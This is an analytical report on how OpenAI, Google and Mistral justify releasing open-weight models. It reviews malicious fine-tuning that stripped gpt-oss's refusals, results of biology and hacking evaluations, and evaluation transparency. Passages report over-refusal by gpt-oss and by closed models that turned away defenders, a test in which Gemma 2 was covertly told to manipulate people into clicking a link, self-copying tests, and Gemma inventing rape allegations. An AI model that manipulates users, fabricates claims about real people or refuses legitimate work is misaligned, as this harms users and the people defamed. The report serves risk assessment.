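OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. To judge how close gpt-oss came to that threshold, OpenAI compared it with human experts, a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

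Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on four tests. One was a multiple-choice test of practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Another asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The other two described a failed laboratory procedure and asked how to correct it. One used published procedures, and the other, TroubleshootingBench, used procedures that weren't online, which scientists had written down from their own work.

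| Score (%) | gpt-oss-120b before MFT | After MFT | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Written answers on threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3 Thinking) | 72.0 | About 20 |
| Published procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| Unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

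Before MFT, the model scored zero on the written answers because it refused the questions. Afterwards, it scored more than three times as high as the experts, although their score is approximate. On practical know-how, it scored below the 80% that OpenAI got by taking the experts' most common answer to each question, but above the 63% scored by an individual expert at the 80th percentile.

It did much worse at correcting laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had added training material aimed at this weakness. On published procedures, MFT raised its score by less than two points, to 28.2%, while the median expert scored 42%. It fell even further short of a second expert score, 54%, which the paper describes as that of an expert at the 80th percentile and the model card describes as the experts' consensus.

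o3 was about 11 points ahead on published procedures and 6.5 ahead on unpublished ones, and the two models were nearly level on the other tests. The text of the paper puts the fine-tuned model one point above o3 on practical know-how, but the scores in the paper's own chart put o3 slightly ahead, and so does the model card. The same slip appears in Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an online summary, although the summary's own table of scores contradicts it. A one-point difference doesn't affect OpenAI's conclusion either way.

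SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In the model card, which also covers SecureBio's hands-on testing, OpenAI was more reassuring, describing the model as less reliable than o3 and weaker in depth.

The tests also produced a disappointing result about data filtering, one of the few safeguards with a reasonable chance of surviving fine-tuning. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biology material. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the halving, and compared the two. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving seems to have made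 little difference, perhaps because it was too mild. The researchers thought this might also mean that attackers couldn't gain much quickly by adding biology material back.

### The hacking results

OpenAI tested the models' hacking ability on practice challenges from competitions, in which a model has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden string. It also tested them on five simulated networks, where a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. On professional-level challenges, MFT improved gpt-oss-120b only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three percentage points behind o3. No model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks unaided.

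The model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of its failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning good approaches too soon. None of the several other methods they tried improved its performance by more than four points. They also estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-resourced group privately searching open-source code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection long before making them all.

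Wallace and colleagues had no scores from human hackers, but they expected that a professional could solve all five networks and most of the challenges. Even without that comparison, the results showed that gpt-oss was far below the High level in use at the time. OpenAI had also judged o3 to be well below that level.

### Does the argument justify the release?

OpenAI never set out its whole argument in one place. Put together from the launch post, the model card and the paper, it runs as follows:

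1. Even after MFT, gpt-oss-120b stays below High in biology and hacking.
2. It is weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.
3. It adds little to the dangerous capabilities of existing open-weight models.
4. Open-weight models bring benefits that closed ones don't.
5. OpenAI should therefore release it.

The hacking tests support the claim that the model stays below OpenAI's High threshold. The biology tests support it less firmly, because the High threshold in biology concerns help for novices and no novices took part. OpenAI inferred from the model's trouble with laboratory procedures that it wouldn't help a novice much. That inference is reasonable, since a novice whose experiment fails needs help with those procedures. But OpenAI didn't publish the scores that would have counted as High, so outsiders can see that the model fell short of experts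 on two tests but not how close it came to the threshold.

The tests mostly support the comparison with o3, but the comparison justifies the release less than it seems to. OpenAI judged o3 acceptable under the same framework and unpublished thresholds, so if these are too lenient, it misjudged both models. The comparison also used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, which the public couldn't use. Wallace and colleagues treated it as a stand-in for what attackers might get by tricking o3, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This is fair for hacking, because the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tests. In biology it probably overstates what attackers could already get, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts.

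Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss did only slightly better on practical know-how and no better on the written answers, partly because of timing. The fine-tuned model scored seven points higher on practical know-how than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open rival when testing began, but only one point higher than Kimi K2, which came out during testing. OpenAI would have had a weaker case for releasing gpt-oss on its original schedule.

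The fine-tuned model still led its open rivals on both tests of laboratory procedures, by about four points on published ones and seven on unpublished ones. These are the tests on which every model trailed the experts, so they probably come closest to measuring what a novice would still lack. On the unpublished procedures, the model beat its rivals by a statistically significant margin even before MFT. However, OpenAI hadn't retrained the rivals or given them web access, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". They also warned that small additions could eventually accumulate to a dangerous level.

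OpenAI considered how much risk gpt-oss added to that of existing open models, but it did not measure the benefits. If Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking already posed most of the danger, they may also have provided much of the benefit. gpt-oss mainly added strong performance from a model small enough to run on one processor. But a small model is also cheaper for an attacker to retrain and run, and Wallace and colleagues listed ease of use among the factors that their scores leave out. OpenAI's risk estimate therefore omits the effect of the model's small size, the feature that did most to make it useful.

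OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it release a model below the High threshold without proof that the release will do any good. The tests are fairly strong evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little risk of catastrophe in 2025. With a risk that small, even modest benefits could have justified the release, and it was probably a good decision. But readers have to judge this for themselves, because OpenAI didn't weigh the benefits against the harms it hadn't tested for, such as fraud.

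Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a final decision on risk also depends on threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. In the first version of the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead concluded that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, which is closer to what they tested.

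### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. METR also read transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. OpenAI used the reviewers' advice when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

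OpenAI wanted only recommendations from reviewers that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests and could be carried out in 14 working days. METR said it didn't assess the model's overall abilities or "evaluate the merits of releasing its weights". OpenAI accurately announced that three independent expert groups had reviewed its method, but that doesn't mean they approved the release.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. So readers can't learn from METR how OpenAI's explanation of its thresholds changed between versions.

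METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations that OpenAI received from its reviewers, and marked six of its own as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test with published procedures. METR had noticed that o3 beat the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests and fell short only on this one, so a model's rating might depend on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. It also made these changes:

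- It added training material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
- It created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions a model couldn't have met in its training data.
- It described more clearly the attackers it had in mind.
- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability.

OpenAI reported that it had acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR reported that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table of results adds up to eight.

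OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations from reviewers. One was to use more elaborate tools across all the tests, which OpenAI expected to bring little further gain. Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its risk thresholds because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, reasoning that no other test measured the same ability. The third recommendation, which bears on the comparison with o3, was to calculate how far open models could fill the gaps that closed models leave when they refuse. OpenAI replied that the calculation would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI is right about the calculation, but for the same reason its tests can't measure how much a closed model's refusals hold back someone with a plainly harmful request.

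METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI defines High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes the decision holistically. It later said that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them. METR counted its recommendation as only partially addressed. A threshold test is much less useful if outsiders can't see the threshold, because they can't check whether the company changed it after seeing the results.

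### Other verdicts, and complaints about refusals

Casper and colleagues noted that malicious fine-tuning (MFT) went further than the testing other developers reported. Paper Notes predicted that MFT could become a standard test before open-weight releases, but pointed out that outsiders can't easily repeat the study because it relied on OpenAI's private data, methods and computing. OpenAI withheld the details and the modified models to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, but the public still has to rely on a company's tests of its own product, checked only by a small group of outside reviewers.

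*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post, had already criticized OpenAI's biology tests of an earlier model, o1-preview. It pointed out that the model did about as well on one test as human experts using Google, and that OpenAI hadn't reported the experts' score. The post concluded that the test was no evidence that the model couldn't help a novice. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published expert scores for each of its main biology tests. But the fine-tuned model easily beat the experts on written answers, which raises a similar doubt about whether it could help a novice. The reassuring results come almost entirely from the tests of laboratory procedures.

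Many users complained that gpt-oss refused too many requests, including harmless ones. The model card doesn't show how common this was, because OpenAI reported no test of how often the models refused reasonable requests. It did report how often they avoided unsafe answers, but a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on that measure.

Excessive refusals reduce the benefits of a release and may do little to reduce its worst risks. A teacher or nurse who downloads gpt-oss has to accept its refusals, but the attackers OpenAI had in mind can remove them, as OpenAI did without harming the model's general abilities. Refusals are still useful to companies that offer gpt-oss to customers, but those companies need to add their own protections. In tests of whether users could override a company's instructions, gpt-oss-120b followed the company's instructions less often than o4-mini.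 For example, it kept its instructions secret 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini.

### OpenAI's position since the release

In the gpt-oss launch post, OpenAI wrote that its open models complement its hosted ones, which it recommended to developers who need image support, built-in tools or easy integration with its platform. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss, and promised to publish a report and a set of test data from the results.

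OpenAI later released the open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models, which sort and filter text for other AI systems and online platforms. It recommends the original gpt-oss models for chat. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* reports attacks on the safeguard models and concludes that no version gives adequate protection on its own, especially in conversation. OpenAI hadn't designed them for conversation, but Cisco noted that anyone who downloads them can use them that way.

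gpt-oss-120b was still useful to OpenAI a year after its release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* used it to measure the performance of the company's new chip. A public model suits this purpose because rival chipmakers can run it too. But OpenAI's newest models have remained closed. In its list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026, which includes several models in the GPT-6 family, OpenAI didn't describe any of them as open-weight.

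OpenAI's safety rules make it hard to release the weights of its best models. In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI treated the closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of such a model, and an attacker with the weights could remove most of the safeguards OpenAI uses.

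Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach High, and developers would then need new methods to keep releasing them safely. They suggested research on models that resist harmful retraining, and investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks. Under its current rules, OpenAI can publish a model that reaches High only if its safeguards still work after an attacker has the weights.

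## How does Google weigh benefits against risks for Gemma?

Since February 2024, Google has published the weights of four generations of Gemma, a family of small models, while keeping its more capable Gemini models closed. From the start, it has promised to release a model only if the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, allowed it to release gpt-oss without showing that the release would have any benefit.

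### The release rule

When Google released the first Gemma models, it said in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) that it releases a model only when "the benefits are significant" and the risks of misuse "are low or can be mitigated". For Gemma, it considered the research and innovation that the models might allow, the access to AI they would bring, and how much access to the models those uses required. The last consideration is close to the question of whether an API would have been enough, but Google didn't publish its answer. It also tested Gemma for abuse against a higher standard than its closed models, because a developer has fewer ways to limit harm once the weights are public.

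Google didn't define "significant" or "low". The clearest sign of what it meant is in *Gemma* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The benefits it listed were new applications in science, education and the arts, lower costs for start-ups and independent developers, and material for safety research. The risks included deepfakes, disinformation and illegal content, as well as invented facts, toxic language and leaks of personal information. Google admitted that it couldn't prevent people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, although its terms of use prohibited this.

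Google then concluded that Gemma would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio" because larger systems were already accessible. For this reason, and because the models were useful for research, auditing and products, it was confident that the benefits outweighed the risks. In practice, "low" risk meant that Gemma added little marginal risk, and "significant" benefits meant that Google could name worthwhile uses.

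Google compared Gemma with existing systems when it weighed the risks but not when it weighed the benefits, which weakens its argument. It discounted the risks because people could already misuse larger systems, but people could already use many of those systems for research and products too. In 2024, Google itself asked NTIA for a rigorous assessment of both risks and benefits.

Google has since changed the wording of the rule. In the Gemma 3 report, it promised to share models only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks". Under the 2024 rule, a model with a serious risk that Google couldn't mitigate would fail however useful it was, but under the newer wording it could pass if the benefits were large enough. In the report, Google didn't explain the change.

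### What Google published for each generation

| | Gemma 1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 and 7 billion | 2.6 to 27 billion | 1 to 27 billion | 2.3 to 31 billion |
| Benefits emphasised | Research, new products, lower barriers | The same, with a model for 15 Indian languages as an example | The same, with an image-safety filter as an example | Private local use, control over data, digital sovereignty |
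| Results on dangerous abilities | None | Scores for hacking, self-copying and persuasion; one word on weapons knowledge | One word on weapons knowledge | None |
| Baseline for risk | Larger accessible systems | Larger, more powerful open models | Larger open models | None given |
| Judgement | Negligible added risk; benefits outweigh risks | Negligible added risk | Negligible added risk | No estimate of added risk |

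Google wrote in 2024 that it had tested the first Gemma models for weapons risks, hacking and the ability to copy themselves to other computers. The safety results in its report came instead from ten public benchmarks of toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and from a comparison with Mistral 7B on about 400 safety prompts, in which the larger Gemma won 58% of the time. These results measure only how the released version behaves.

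*Gemma 2* (2024) is much more informative. It reports the 27-billion-parameter model's scores on some of Google's tests for dangerous abilities, alongside the scores of Google's closed models.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier hacking challenges solved | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking challenges solved | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
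| Steps completed towards copying itself | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| People persuaded to click a suspicious link | 34% | 18% | 36% |

Gemma 2 finished none of the ten self-copying tasks, the easiest of which was installing a Bitcoin wallet. In the link test, Google secretly instructed the chatbot to get participants to click a link, while they thought it was there to help them learn. Google attributed every model's success partly to participants' trust in a paid study. In another test, people gave no more of a £20 bonus to charity after talking to Gemma 2 than they did without talking to a chatbot.

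These results are useful, but they don't support the claim on which the release depended. Google argued that Gemma 2 added negligible risk because there were "larger and more powerful open models", but compared it only with its own models, nearly all of them closed. The report does include a ranking of open and closed models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. Only four open models ranked above Gemma 2 27B: two versions of Llama 3.1, Athene 70B and, by two points, an updated DeepSeek-V2. All four sets of weights came out in July 2024, after Google had published the 27B weights in June. Larger open models were available in June, but none of those in the table ranked above Gemma 2 27B. The ranking doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and Google didn't directly compare Gemma 2's risks with those of larger open models.

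### Gemma 3 and harmful substances

Google chose a "streamlined" set of tests for Gemma 3 because, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), testing a more capable model thoroughly often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It made an exception for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than earlier versions.

The exception was a set of multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google used outside researchers' questions on chemical hazards and wrote the rest itself. It published one finding, that the models' knowledge in these areas "is low". It didn't publish the models' scores, the number of questions, what score would have counted as high, or how experts or other models did on the same questions.

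A low score on such a test is mildly reassuring, since a model that gets basic facts wrong is unlikely to guide anyone through the harder stages. But the test measures recall, and an attacker can make up for a model's poor recall with a textbook or fine-tuning. Google reported no test of a fine-tuned Gemma 3. Five months later, OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss before and after training it to be more dangerous.

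Google again judged the added risk negligible for Gemma 3, this time because of "the number of larger powerful open models available". It had written "more powerful" in the Gemma 2 report. Dropping "more" was prudent because only one open model, DeepSeek-R1, ranked above Gemma 3 27B in Google's table.

### Gemma 4: more capability, less evidence

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, added a 12-billion-parameter version in June, and published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) in July. In late November, Google DeepMind's documentation site still showed Gemma 4 as the newest generation.

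Google now makes a more specific case for Gemma's benefits. Its launch post, *Gemma 4*, emphasises that people can run the models offline on phones and laptops, keep their data private and avoid depending on a cloud provider. All of these require the weights. The post also cites BgGPT, a Bulgarian-language model that the research institute INSAIT built from an earlier Gemma, and work with Yale University on cancer therapy. BgGPT is the better example of what openness adds because outsiders made it, whereas Google was involved in the Yale project and could have shared the model privately. Google DeepMind also developed CellGemma, a model built on Gemma 4 to predict how cells respond to drugs, so Google could have shared that model privately too. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the company released it in December.

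The "Benefits" section of Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, is one sentence long. It describes the models as high-performing and responsibly designed compared with others of similar size. That description would be equally true if Google had kept the models closed.

Google gives less evidence about safety. It wrote that Gemma 4 produced "minimal policy violations" and improved on earlier versions in every category of content safety, such as hate speech and harassment, but gave no figures. The report has no results on weapons, hacking or self-copying. In 2024, Google held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models, but it now says Gemma undergoes the same evaluations as Gemini.

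Yet Google's reason for testing Gemma 3's weapons knowledge applies much more strongly to Gemma 4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3%, compared with 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3 model. On a hard set of command-line tasks, the score rose from 4% to 36%. A reader of the report can't tell whether Google ran the relevant tests or what the results were, though it may well have run them and found nothing alarming. Those results would matter most to someone checking whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

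Google also gave up one of its earlier precautions. Under the 2024 terms of use, developers agreed to avoid harmful uses, but Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition. In *Gemma 4* (2026), a separate post on its open-source blog, Google presented this as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service". The terms had never stopped a determined criminal, so the added danger is probably small, and honest users benefit from a standard licence. But Google had counted the terms as part of its approach to safe release, and it didn't discuss their removal in the safety section of the July report.

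Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of dangerous capability at which Google should protect a model's weights from theft and limit misuse of the deployed model. Publishing the weights of such a model would make protection against theft pointless and misuse harder to limit. In the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports, Google promised to uphold the framework's commitments, but it didn't explain how they apply to a model that anyone can download or say how close Gemma came to any of the levels.

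### Why does size matter?

Google's argument depends on Gemma being small. A small model is usually weaker than the large open models already available, so releasing it should add little risk. It is also usually weaker than Gemini, so tests of Gemini should cover it too.

But size is becoming a poor guide to capability. Google advertises that Gemma 4 outperforms models 20 times its size, and that its smallest version, with 2.3 billion parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemma 2 had beaten Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on the easier hacking challenges. Inferring Gemma's safety from Gemini's also works only if the Gemini model passed its tests without help from filters and monitoring. Google didn't say which model's test results it had used in place of Gemma 3's.

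By June 2026, seven open models ranked above the largest Gemma 4 on Arena, so Google could have argued more convincingly than in 2024 that stronger open models were available. But the smallest of the seven has 744 billion parameters and needs a rack of expensive processors to run, whereas the largest Gemma 4 fits in about 19 gigabytes of memory when compressed. For a fraudster with one good graphics card, the fair way to measure the risk Gemma adds is to compare it with the best other model that runs on that card.

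Gemma 4 was ahead of that baseline. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* product page gives it an Arena score of 1451, compared with 1404 for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 3.5 27B and 1354 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. By the standard formula for such scores, people would prefer Gemma's answer to Qwen's about 57% of the time. This modest lead suggests a modest added risk for most kinds of misuse. It also suggests a modest benefit to a school or clinic with the same graphics card, unless Gemma does something for them that Qwen can't.

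### The senator's complaint and the withdrawal

In autumn 2025, a Gemma model was asked whether anyone had accused Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, of rape. It produced an account of an allegation from a 1987 state campaign, with links to news articles. There had been no such accusation, the campaign was in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. In a letter published by her office, Blackburn told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the answer was defamation "produced and distributed by a Google-owned AI model". At an earlier Senate hearing, she had challenged a Google representative about false child-abuse allegations that Gemma had produced against her and the activist Robby Starbuck.

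Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Android Authority (2025) reported in *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* that Google said it hadn't meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions, and that developers could still reach it through an API. In a second letter on 21 November, announced in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Blackburn complained that Google had failed to respond meaningfully. Her office added that Google had blamed "technical issues" without explaining how it would prevent a recurrence.

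Blackburn also saw the answers as part of a pattern of smearing conservatives, according to her office's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025). Google's own figures suggest a simpler explanation, that Gemma often gets facts wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the largest Gemma 3 scored 10 out of 100, while the closed Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 44.3. A model this inaccurate will make false claims about people of every political view. Google had listed invented facts among Gemma's risks since 2024 and had judged that risk acceptable.

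The withdrawal stopped visitors to a Google website from getting such answers there and taking them as Google's word. These visitors were the people least likely to know the model's limits. But the withdrawal did not affect copies that others had downloaded, or products built on them. Google counted 400 million Gemma downloads and more than 100,000 modified versions by April 2026, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads had passed one billion by August. The number of users is much smaller, because one person can download a model many times, but nobody can correct all the copies. Google could only publish a better model and hope that people switched. In April 2026, it offered Gemma 4 in AI Studio.

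### What outsiders made of the documentation

Outside reviewers have focused on what Google left out. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, pointed out that Google published the Gemma 4 report three months after the weights, and that neither of the report's two versions gives the amount of training data. Google did disclose this for Gemma 3, whose largest model was trained on 14 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). NVIDIA offers Gemma 4 on its own platform, and its model card lists the testing data as "Undisclosed".

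Kili also warned that fine-tuning erodes Gemma's safety training, and that the damage is greater when fine-tuning can change more of the model. Companies that adapt Gemma for harmless purposes therefore need to test it again, as Google advises. Google ran its own safety tests without filters, which is the right way to test a model that people will download, but it didn't report how any Gemma 4 model behaves after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests.

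## How does Mistral justify its open releases, and what does EU law make it show?

Google says it weighs benefits against risks before releasing a Gemma model, while Mistral has mostly argued for open weights in general. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Over three years, its reasons for releasing open weights have shifted from competition towards European independence and computer security. The company is also subject to the EU's AI Act, which exempts many open models from paperwork but not the most capable ones. In October 2026, Mistral published the weights of a model with a trillion parameters.

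### From competition to access that nobody can cut off

When Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it wrote that it wanted to build a credible alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. It also argued that a community of outside developers was the best protection against censorship and bias, and that businesses could adapt open models to their own needs. The oligopoly argument implies that concentrated power is a harm in itself, so a release that reduces it could be worthwhile even if some people misuse the model. But Mistral didn't estimate how much one release would help, and nobody can weigh the gain in competition against the increase in fraud without measuring both.

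Mensch responded separately to concerns about misuse, arguing that governments should regulate applications rather than models. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, he compared a model to a programming language. He argued that the law bans malware but doesn't regulate C, even though people can write malware in it. Unlike C, however, a model can write malware for people who ask. Regulating applications works for a bank or hospital, which the law can hold responsible for the products it builds. But like Databricks's proposal to NTIA, it does little about criminals who run a model privately.

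By 2026, Mistral was presenting open weights mainly as protection against losing access to a model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, called business continuity the top request from customers in regulated industries. They had a recent reason to worry, because in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Stock argued that nobody can do this to a model whose weights are public. Lample made a similar point about cyber defence in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026), saying that a security team can't rely on a model that "might disappear one day, or might be too limited".

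This is Mistral's best argument, because a hosted model can't provide the benefit even if its owner means well. The same feature creates the main risk, since nobody can cut off an attacker either.

European independence is a weaker reason to publish weights. Mistral trained its newest model, Mistral Large 4, in its own European data centres and planned to offer a hosted version there under European law. A ministry that wanted to avoid American and Chinese providers could use that version, although it would depend on Mistral. Ortiz notes that the model is too large for a desktop computer and may be impractical for some universities to run, so many customers will probably use somebody else's servers.

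Stock also questioned whether companies could trust Chinese open-weight models, Mistral's closest competitors. He told Nolan that these models might become subject to export controls, and that they could be altered to leak a company's secrets. The first concern fits poorly with his argument about access, because a company that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep it and would lose only later versions. The second is more serious, but it is a reason to check every model, including Mistral's. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3*, on Mistral's previous flagship, records open weights but no information about the training data, which outsiders would need to trace the source of odd behaviour.

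### Which models did Mistral keep closed?

| Model | Released | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Open weights, free for research, paid licence for commercial use |
| Ministral 3B | October 2024 | Closed |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
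| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Open weights, after about three weeks as a hosted preview |

Mistral gave commercial reasons for keeping some models closed. When it launched Mistral Large in February 2024, Mensch said that sales would pay for research and that the company would keep both open and closed products. Its choices fit that explanation better than a fear of misuse. According to the encyclopedia article *Mistral AI*, Ministral 3B was proprietary even though it is small enough to run on a phone, while anyone can download the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3.

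### Safeguards on the early models

Mistral did little to make its first models safe. It warned that the chat version of Mistral 7B had no moderation mechanism, and said it hoped the community would help add one. Paul Röttger, a researcher who tests the safety of language models, wrote that after 20 minutes with the model he was shocked by how readily it followed malicious instructions. The news site 404 Media publicised the model's answers about murder and ethnic cleansing.

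In its paper on the model, Mistral offered a partial remedy, a short instruction that a company could place before every conversation, telling the model to avoid harmful content. With the instruction, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in Mistral's test. But anyone running the model could leave the instruction out. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, it warned that without such an instruction that model would do whatever it was told.

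Mistral later put more effort into separate filters. It launched a hosted moderation service in November 2024 and released Shieldstral, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters that screens text and images, in August 2026. Filters suit a company that wants to deal with misuse in applications, but they work only where someone installs them.

In May 2025, Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security tools, reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, had much weaker safeguards than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are closed models. It found the Pixtral models 60 times more likely to produce text about the sexual exploitation of children, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety,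 was working with the child-protection group Thorn, and would study the results. Enkrypt had a commercial interest in finding problems, and a comparison with other open-weight models would have been a better test of marginal risk, but the choice of rivals is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Three weeks of testing for Mistral Large 4

Mistral was more careful with Large 4. It launched a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In between, it planned to let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with less moderation and greater hacking ability. Testing this version is better than testing the public one, because it is closer to what an attacker would have after removing the model's refusals.

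But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 28% to 41%, and Mistral also reported "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity. Anyone who finished testing in the first week had tested a weaker model than the one Mistral released to the public.

Mistral justified releasing a model that is good at hacking by arguing that defenders need it. Security teams often have to reproduce an attack to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it. On a test in which models reproduce a flaw in open-source software and then repair it, the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Mistral argued that attackers already trick closed models into helping them, while honest defenders are refused.

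After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the staff who responded tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Nolan. Open weights therefore helped defenders in a real emergency. But the model they needed was already available, so Mistral's Large 4 adds most for defenders who can't or won't use a Chinese model.

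If Claude refuses to reproduce a flaw and Large 4 doesn't, releasing Large 4 gives attackers help they couldn't get from Claude without tricking it. But Large 4 probably added little risk beyond that of open-weight models people could already download. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an independent test of finding and fixing flaws, Mistral reported 51% for Large 4, 56% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 57% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These scores also cast doubt on Stock's description of Large 4 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

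Mistral's main safety figure was Large 4's 96.6% average refusal rate for malicious hacking requests across three public tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. These figures cover only the released version, and they depend on the model recognising bad intentions from the wording of a request. An attacker can ask for the same working attack that a defender needs and give the same reason a defender would.

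### Where the EU's open-source exemption ends

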